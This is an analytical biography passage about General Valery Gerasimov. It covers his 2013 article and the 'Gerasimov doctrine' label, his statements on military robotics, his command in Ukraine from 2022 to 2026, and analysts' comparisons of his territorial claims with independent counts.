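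The analyst Anna Borshchevskaya has noted that Gerasimov's 2019 speech described what Russia had already done, and that the tsars and the Soviet Union had also fought limited wars. The speech is therefore poor evidence that he had a new strategy in mind in 2015. The approach worked for a while, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024, but it depended on local allies willing to take most of the casualties.

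### "The Value of Science Is in Foresight"

Gerasimov is best known outside Russia for an article published on 26 February 2013 in Voyenno-promyshlennyy Kuryer, a Russian weekly on the arms industry. It was based on his first address as Chief of the General Staff to the Academy of Military Sciences.

He began with the Arab Spring, the uprisings that had spread across the Middle East and North Africa since late 2010. He argued that a stable country could become a battlefield within months or even days. In his view, states no longer declared war, and the line between war and peace was fading. Governments increasingly got their way through political, economic, humanitarian and information measures, combined with protest inside the target country. Special forces and other covert military measures supported these, and open force might come later under the name of peacekeeping. A chart put the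 ratio of non-military to military measures at four to one. Such measures are hard to count, so the ratio is best read as "mostly non-military".

In the second half of the argument, Gerasimov said he wanted Russian military scientists to develop a full theory of "asymmetric" operations, in which one side avoids the other's strengths. He told them not to copy foreign armies, and quoted the Soviet theorist Alexander Svechin on how every war has its own logic. Thomas counted eleven places in the speech where Gerasimov called for new "forms and methods" of warfare. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Gerasimov Appeals for Military Science to Forge New Forms of Combat*, his approach to the military scientists built on speeches by Makarov and on earlier Russian and Soviet theorists.

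### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

Few people in the West noticed the article until after Russia seized Crimea. In July 2014 Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian security, published an English translation on his blog with his own comments, and put "Gerasimov doctrine" in the title. Western officials and journalists were trying to make sense of masked soldiers, local proxies and Russian denials, and the article by Russia's top general seemed to explain them all. The phrase soon came to mean a Russian master plan for defeating the West without open war.

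Galeotti withdrew the label "Gerasimov doctrine" and apologised for creating it in a 2018 article for Foreign Policy. He explained that he had wanted a catchy title and that Gerasimov's text was not a doctrine. (In Russia, a military doctrine is an official document approved by the president.) He also thought that readers had misunderstood the subject, because Gerasimov was describing how he believed Western governments overthrew regimes they disliked. Dmitry Stefanovich agreed in The Moscow Times in March 2019 that there had never been a Gerasimov doctrine.

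Gerasimov's later speeches support Galeotti's reading. In 2016 he described "colour revolutions", his term for uprisings organised from abroad, as a threat that Russia had to counter. In 2017 he used the American role in Libya as an example of the new methods, citing the no-fly zone, the naval blockade and private military companies. In the 2013 article he had also asked scholars to produce a theory, which suggests that the General Staff did not already have one.

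The other reading, that the article guided Russian practice, relies mostly on resemblance. Russia used disguised troops, information campaigns and local opposition in Crimea a year later, and Gerasimov announced the special operations command within weeks of the article. But such a command takes longer than a few weeks to prepare, Putin has said that the decision on Crimea was spontaneous, and the campaign in Syria relied heavily on bombing. Some of the quotations used as proof are also ambiguous. In 2016 Gerasimov called Syria a "striking example" of traditional and hybrid methods used together, which can sound like an admission about Russia. But according to Thomas, he described Syria the next year as an American hybrid operation, so he may well have meant the other side.

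The article complained about the West, but Gerasimov also thought the methods it described worked. He was most likely describing what he believed the West was doing and asking for Russian methods to match or defeat it. In 2017 he told the Academy that Russian forces had shown they could conduct "new-type" warfare, a term from his 2013 speech. There is no good evidence that the article shaped the operations in Ukraine or Syria.

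### Robots, drones and artificial intelligence

In the English version of the 2013 article on Quotewise, a quotation website, Gerasimov also mentioned research on artificial intelligence and expected "walking, crawling, jumping and flying robots" on future battlefields. He thought fully robotic formations that could fight independently might be possible in the near future. He was not announcing a Russian project, and the robotics chart that accompanied his speech was about the US Air Force.

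His later statements were more practical, and they mix forecasts with plans and with equipment that Russia already had.

| Date | What he said | What kind of statement it was |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Robotic formations may soon be able to fight independently | Forecast |
| 2014 | Military science should pay special attention to robotics | Research priority |
| December 2017 | Russia had delivered more than 1,800 drones in five years, for 38 new units | Report on an existing programme |
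| 2018 | Work was under way on an automated system to strike targets sooner after finding them | System in development |
| March 2018 | Russia would invest more in drones, ground robots and AI for command | Spending plan |
| March 2019 | Military robots, especially drones, were one of four directions for developing strategy | General priority |

The entries from 2014 onwards are from Thomas, except the March 2018 entry, which comes from Defense One's *Russian Military Chief Lays Out the Kremlin’s High-Tech War Plans* (2018). According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Is Russia on the Doorstep of the Seventh Military Revolution?*, Shoigu made the prediction that Russian industry could soon produce military robots on a large scale.

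Only the 2013 forecast clearly concerns weapons that fight without human direction. The drones in the 2017 figures found targets, jammed radios and helped to direct strikes. Gerasimov said that year that 60 to 70 of them were in the air in Syria on an average day, and he called modern combat "unthinkable" without them. The automated system he described in 2018 was meant to cut the time between finding a target and hitting it by a factor of 2.5. It could do this by passing information to the gunners faster, without a computer choosing what to attack.

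The General Staff also made a lasting organisational change involving drones. Waller and Gorenburg report that by 2024 it had a separate directorate for developing unmanned aircraft.

Gerasimov gained a more formal role in military theory when the Academy of Military Sciences elected him president on 25 December 2020. His predecessor, the theorist Makhmut Gareev, had died a year earlier. McDermott (2021), in *Chief of General Staff Gerasimov Takes Over Russia’s Academy of Military Sciences*, puts the Academy's membership at about 3,300. The Academy is a forum for research and debate and does not command troops or set official doctrine. Gerasimov already had more direct influence over military research through the General Staff's think tank, whose priorities he set. But the Academy post does not require active service, and McDermott expected him to keep it after retiring from the army.

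## The war in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Ben Wallace, then Britain's defence secretary, met Gerasimov and Shoigu in Moscow on 11 February 2022. He said afterwards that both men had told him Russia would not invade, repeating a denial Gerasimov had made in December. Russian forces crossed the border 13 days after the meeting.

Gerasimov almost certainly knew about the invasion plan, since the General Staff draws up such plans. Western officials and journalists generally put him in the small circle that prepared the invasion with Putin and Shoigu. It is less clear how much of the plan was his own. The Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, concluded in 2022 that even deputy heads of General Staff branches learned of the invasion only days beforehand. The secrecy made leaks less likely, but it also excluded people who might have spotted the plan's faults.

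The invasion plan's main fault was that it depended on Ukraine collapsing quickly. Russian columns advanced from the north, east and south at once, too thinly spread to win if the Ukrainians fought hard. They did, and by early April 2022 Russia had pulled back from Kyiv. The expectation of an easy victory seems to have come largely from Putin and the security services, but the General Staff turned it into a military plan that made little provision for the expectation being wrong.

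The army's manpower system, which Gerasimov had overseen since 2012, made matters worse. Brigades mostly left their conscripts at home and went to war short of infantry. Reservists also stayed at home until Putin ordered a partial mobilisation in September 2022.

### Taking over the field command

At first no single general seems to have run the war on the ground. Separate groups of forces attacked from different directions and took their orders from Moscow. In April 2022 Western officials said that Dvornikov, the first commander of Russian forces in Syria, had taken overall charge, but the Russian government did not announce the appointment.

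Gerasimov visited the front near Izium, in eastern Ukraine, at the end of that month. Ukrainian forces struck a command post there, apparently after he had left. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that American officials had known about the trip and kept it from Ukraine, because they feared that killing him would escalate the war.

On 8 October 2022, after Ukraine had routed Russian forces in the Kharkiv region, the defence ministry publicly named Sergei Surovikin as commander of the Joint Group of Forces, which covers all Russian troops fighting in Ukraine. Surovikin withdrew from the city of Kherson in November and had his troops dig long defensive lines across the south. On 11 January 2023 the ministry gave the command to Gerasimov and made Surovikin one of his three deputies, alongside Oleg Salyukov and Alexei Kim.

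The ministry explained that the army's tasks had grown and that its branches needed to work together more closely. Many analysts thought instead that Putin wanted a general who would attack, or that Shoigu and Gerasimov were reasserting themselves against Surovikin and his ally Yevgeny Prigozhin, the owner of the Wagner mercenary group, though these explanations could all be true.

The appointment also removed a check on the field commander. In Syria the General Staff had overseen a separate commander, but in Ukraine Gerasimov was now both chief of the General Staff and field commander.

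### Offensives and a mutiny, January to July 2023

In Gerasimov's first offensives, in the winter and early spring of 2023, Russian troops attacked at several points in eastern Ukraine and gained little ground. Near Vuhledar, a mining town in the Donetsk region, columns of armoured vehicles drove into minefields and artillery fire. The one notable success was the capture of the city of Bakhmut, which Wagner took in May after months of assaults and heavy casualties.

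Prigozhin blamed the high command for his losses. In a video in May 2023 he stood among the bodies of his men and shouted at Shoigu and Gerasimov by name, demanding ammunition. In June the defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it, which would have ended Wagner's independence. On 24 June Wagner troops took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, demanded that Shoigu and Gerasimov be handed over, and sent a column towards Moscow. They shot down several Russian aircraft on the way. Prigozhin called the column back that evening after the president of Belarus brokered a deal, and died in a plane crash two months later.

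After the mutiny, Gerasimov was not seen in public until 10 July, when the ministry released footage of him at work. He kept his position despite the most direct challenge any Russian commander had faced in decades. Surovikin lost his post as head of the aerospace forces that August, but Gorenburg and colleagues found "surprisingly few" removals connected with the mutiny.

A less violent protest came from Major General Ivan Popov, who commanded Gerasimov's old army, the 58th Combined Arms Army. The army was then holding part of the front in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. In a recording that a member of parliament published on 12 July, Popov told his troops that he had lost his job for reporting problems to his superiors. He said that the army lacked the means to find and destroy Ukrainian artillery, and that many men were dying as a result. He accused an unnamed senior commander of striking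 the army from behind at its hardest moment. Many listeners took him to mean Gerasimov.

A court sentenced Popov to five years for fraud in April 2025. Even if he was guilty, his fate would have discouraged other generals from reporting bad news to their superiors.

### From defence to attack, and Kursk

Popov's former army held against the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which began in June 2023 and aimed to reach the Sea of Azov and cut the Russian-held south in two. Ukrainian brigades met deep minefields, helicopters and artillery, and by November they had advanced only a short distance towards the coast. Surovikin deserves much of the credit for the defences, which his troops began building before Gerasimov took over. But Gerasimov was in command during the battle, which was the clearest Russian success of the war up to that point.

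Gerasimov attacked again in October 2023, around the fortified town of Avdiivka in the Donetsk region, and Russian troops took the town on 17 February 2024. Andrei Morozov, a pro-war blogger serving in the Russian army, put the Russian dead at 16,000. This was one man's estimate, but he had no wish to help Ukraine by exaggerating Russian losses. He said he had been forced to delete the figure, and he killed himself days after the town fell.

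Ukraine surprised Gerasimov on 6 August 2024 by sending troops into Russia's Kursk region. According to Bloomberg, he had dismissed warnings about a build-up near the border. On the second day he told Putin that Russian forces had stopped the advance, but it continued, and within weeks Ukraine held about 1,300 square kilometres by its own count. Putin put the FSB, the main domestic security service, in charge of a "counter-terrorist operation" in the region, so Gerasimov did not control the whole response.

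Russia took more than eight months to drive Ukrainian forces out of the Kursk region. On 26 April 2025 Gerasimov told Putin that the region was free, though Ukraine denied that the fighting was over. He also thanked the North Korean soldiers who had taken part, which was the first time Moscow had openly confirmed their role.

Gerasimov's handling of Kursk after Ukraine invaded can reasonably be defended. Ukraine wanted him to pull troops out of the Donetsk region, but he largely kept his main offensive there going. It is hard to excuse, however, that he was surprised on Russian territory in the third year of the war.

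### Criminal charges

On 24 June 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Gerasimov and Shoigu over missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's electricity network from 10 October 2022 to at least 9 March 2023. The warrants allege two war crimes (directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm to civilians) and the crime against humanity of inhumane acts.

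Some of the power stations and substations may have been legitimate military targets. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected harm to civilians from striking even those was clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Reasonable grounds are enough for a warrant, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Surovikin held the field command for the first three months of that period, so the case against Gerasimov for those months depends on his authority as Chief of the General Staff. Such a case is possible because the court can hold a superior responsible for ordering a crime or for failing to control the forces that committed it.

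In August 2026 Ukraine issued a notice of suspicion against Gerasimov, which formally made him a suspect in a criminal case there. The notice is an accusation made before any trial by prosecutors of a country at war with Russia. Russia does not recognise the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court and will not hand him over to the court or to Ukraine.

### His battlefield reports

Gerasimov regularly reports on the war to Putin or to his commanders, often on camera. The Institute for the Study of War checks his claims against geolocated footage, meaning video or photographs that analysts have matched to a particular place. It also compares his claims with posts by milbloggers, Russian pro-war commentators who report on the fighting, usually on Telegram.

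On 26 October 2025 Gerasimov told Putin that Russian troops had encircled Ukrainian forces in two places. He said up to 5,500 Ukrainian soldiers were trapped near Pokrovsk, in the Donetsk region, and 18 battalions at Kupyansk, in the Kharkiv region. The Institute for the Study of War found no evidence for either encirclement, and several military bloggers said he was lying. One pointed to a gap several kilometres wide between the Russian groups at Pokrovsk. Another was less critical and expected the report to become true soon.

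Russian troops took most of Pokrovsk in the winter of 2025–26. Gerasimov reported the capture of Kupyansk in November 2025, but Ukraine began to retake much of the town that same month, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 20, 2026* (2026). In May 2026 he was still claiming advances west of Kupyansk.

The figures for 2026 allow a more systematic comparison. The April findings below come from the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 21, 2026* (2026), and the October findings come from *Перебільшили успіхи Росії на фронті у 65 разів* (2026), a summary of the Institute's work by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal.

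| Date of report | Area and period | Gerasimov's claim | Institute's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2026 | Whole front, since 1 January | Over 1,700 sq km, 80 settlements | 381.5 sq km, 13 settlements |
| 21 April 2026 | Whole front, March and April | About 700 sq km, 34 settlements | Net loss of 59.79 sq km, 2 settlements taken |
| 16 October 2026 | Whole front, since 1 September | Over 1,800 sq km, 92 settlements | Net loss of 122 sq km |
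| 16 October 2026 | Donetsk region, since 1 September | About 500 sq km, 23 settlements | Net loss of 198.28 sq km, 3 settlements taken |
| 16 October 2026 | Zaporizhzhia region, since 1 September | Over 180 sq km, 10 settlements (east of the region only) | 104.5 sq km, 8 settlements |

The Institute's method could make Gerasimov look worse than he deserves, because troops can hold ground for some time before any footage of it appears. For April, though, the Institute also worked out the most generous total it could. It added every area that Russian troops had merely infiltrated and every unconfirmed claim by other Russian sources, and reached 715 square kilometres, 42 percent of his figure. He also said that Russian troops had entered the village of Zaporozhets. A map published the day before by Rybar, a prominent pro-Russian milblogger, showed it firmly in Ukrainian hands, and Russian aircraft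 and artillery had recently been bombarding it. (Reuters, in The Star's *Russia has taken 1,700 square km of Ukraine this year* (2026), could not verify the claims.)

The October comparison has a different problem, because a net figure subtracts the ground that Ukraine retook, while Gerasimov was counting only what Russia had captured. UNN's *путін заявив про захоплення 6500 кв. км України* (2026) reports that Putin claimed at the same meeting that Russia had taken about 6,500 square kilometres since the start of the year, while the Institute estimated a net Russian gain of 144.51. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, says in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine’s Top General Says* (2026) that his forces have retaken over 1,200 square kilometres in 2026. If the Institute's and Drapatyi's figures are roughly right, Russia captured about 1,350 square kilometres before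 losing most of it again, and Putin's figure would still be almost five times that.

Ukraine rejected the October report the next day, including its claim that Russia had captured the town of Dobropillia, The Straits Times' *Ukraine says Russia's claimed territorial advances are 'an illusion'* (2026) reported. Data from DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, also contradict the report, according to NV's *Putin and Gerasimov claim new gains in Ukraine* (2026). Gerasimov has made a similar accusation against Ukraine, telling Putin that it has had no real success on the ground and has resorted to publicity stunts, according to RIA Novosti's *ВСУ не достигли своих целей, заявил Герасимов* (2026).

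Gerasimov's claims are sometimes accurate. His October claim for Zaporizhzhia was within two settlements of the Institute's count. But nearly all his large errors favour Russia, and milbloggers who want Russia to win also reject many of those claims, so bias against Russia in the counts cannot be the main explanation for the discrepancies.

The Institute attributes the exaggeration to a Kremlin campaign to convince Western governments that the Ukrainian front is collapsing, so that they press Ukraine to give in. Milbloggers give a more ordinary explanation, that officers report villages as captured "on credit", expecting to take them later, and send "beautiful reports" up the chain of command. In *Russian Commander Reportedly Fired After AI-Faked Battlefield "Victories"*, UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, cites the Institute on a regiment commander who reportedly lost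 his post for deceiving his superiors with AI-altered combat videos. In September 2026 milbloggers were still complaining about lies in the army, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 9, 2026* (Bern, 2026).

Gerasimov may therefore believe some of what he tells Putin. That would be worse for Russia than deliberate propaganda, because commanders would be planning attacks from positions they do not hold. In takeaways carried by Kyiv Post's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 16, 2026* (2026), the Institute suggested that the high command was either unaware of the real situation or unwilling to admit it even to itself. After a year of public corrections from his own side, ignorance can explain only part of his false claims.

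### Why he still has the job

Gerasimov turned 70, the usual age limit for Russian generals, in September 2025. The law lets the president keep the most senior officers on past that age, and Putin has done so with Gerasimov. He was still Chief of the General Staff at the end of October 2026. Lenta.ru's *Данные об отказе Генштаба выполнять договоренности Москвы и Вашингтона оказались фейком* (2026) gave him that title while debunking a fabricated statement in which he refused to accept diplomatic concessions to the United States.

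His deputies have been almost as secure. Gorenburg and colleagues found that the leadership of the General Staff had been "entirely untouched by removals" since 2018. Field commanders lost their jobs in waves in 2022 and 2023, and district commanders now serve a year on average. After Andrei Belousov replaced Shoigu as defence minister in 2024, many senior ministry officials also lost their posts, and some went to prison.

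The finding needs one correction, because in May 2024 the authorities arrested Lieutenant General Vadim Shamarin, a deputy chief of the General Staff who ran military communications. A court later sentenced him to seven years for bribery. The study may have counted him among the ministry's officials. His case was about corruption, so nobody at the top of the General Staff has yet been publicly punished for a military failure.

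Julian Waller, who co-wrote the study, was more critical in an essay published on Gerasimov's 71st birthday by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. He argued that Gerasimov may have been one of Ukraine's "very best friends". Russian units have learned quickly in tactics, drones and arms production, but the strategy has been poor throughout, and four years after failing to take Kyiv the army had still not captured all of the Donbas. Waller thinks keeping the same men in charge has stopped new ideas from reaching the top.

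The argument is plausible but hard to test. Waller calls the data only suggestive, since governments dismiss generals for political and personal reasons as well as for failure. He contrasts Russia with Ukraine, which has had three overall commanders, but says politics played a part in removing both Valerii Zaluzhnyi and Oleksandr Syrskyi. Gorenburg and colleagues warn that rapid turnover among Russia's field commanders may harm the army because new commanders have too little time to learn the job. Rapid turnover could also harm the General Staff, but replacing its chief after 14 years would not be rapid.

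Gerasimov can be defended on the grounds that he took over an army that had lost much of its best equipment and retreated from three fronts. Under his command it stopped a major counteroffensive, went back on the attack, recovered Kursk and kept replacing very heavy losses. Others did much of this work, including Surovikin, the arms industry and the officers who improved drone tactics, but a commander who is blamed for failures below him should also get some credit for successes there. The defence is weaker for 2026. By the Institute's count the army lost ground in September, while Putin claimed it had seized 1,301 square kilometres that month (NV, *Putin claims Russia seized 1,301 square kilometers in September*, 2026).

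Putin probably keeps Gerasimov for political more than military reasons. Waller points out that Putin prefers ageing allies in top security posts, and suggests that this protection lets Gerasimov protect his own deputies. Prigozhin's mutiny may also have helped Gerasimov. Dismissing him soon afterwards would have looked like giving in to it, and a more popular general could be a threat to Putin.

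Gerasimov may also no longer run the war from day to day. Mikhail Teplinsky and Alexei Kim are each rumoured to have been the real commander at earlier stages, and Andrei Mordvichev since 2025. Waller, who reports these rumours, calls the sources unreliable. In August 2026 the Lithuanian news site 15min, in *Rusijoje jau sklando gandai*, reported rumours about Gerasimov's future and listed three possible successors.

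The Kremlin contradicts the rumours that someone else has taken over Gerasimov's command. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on 2 July 2026 that Putin and Gerasimov met almost daily about Ukraine, usually off camera (Ilyukhin, 2026, *Путин и глава Генштаба Герасимов встречаются почти ежедневно*). Putin made a similar statement the next day (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Герасимов почти ежедневно докладывает о ситуации на СВО, заявил Путин*). Both men had reason to present the command as stable, and a general can brief the president every day on operations that someone else directs. Still, the rumours have named three different men in three years, and no rumour has come with evidence that Gerasimov gave up the command.
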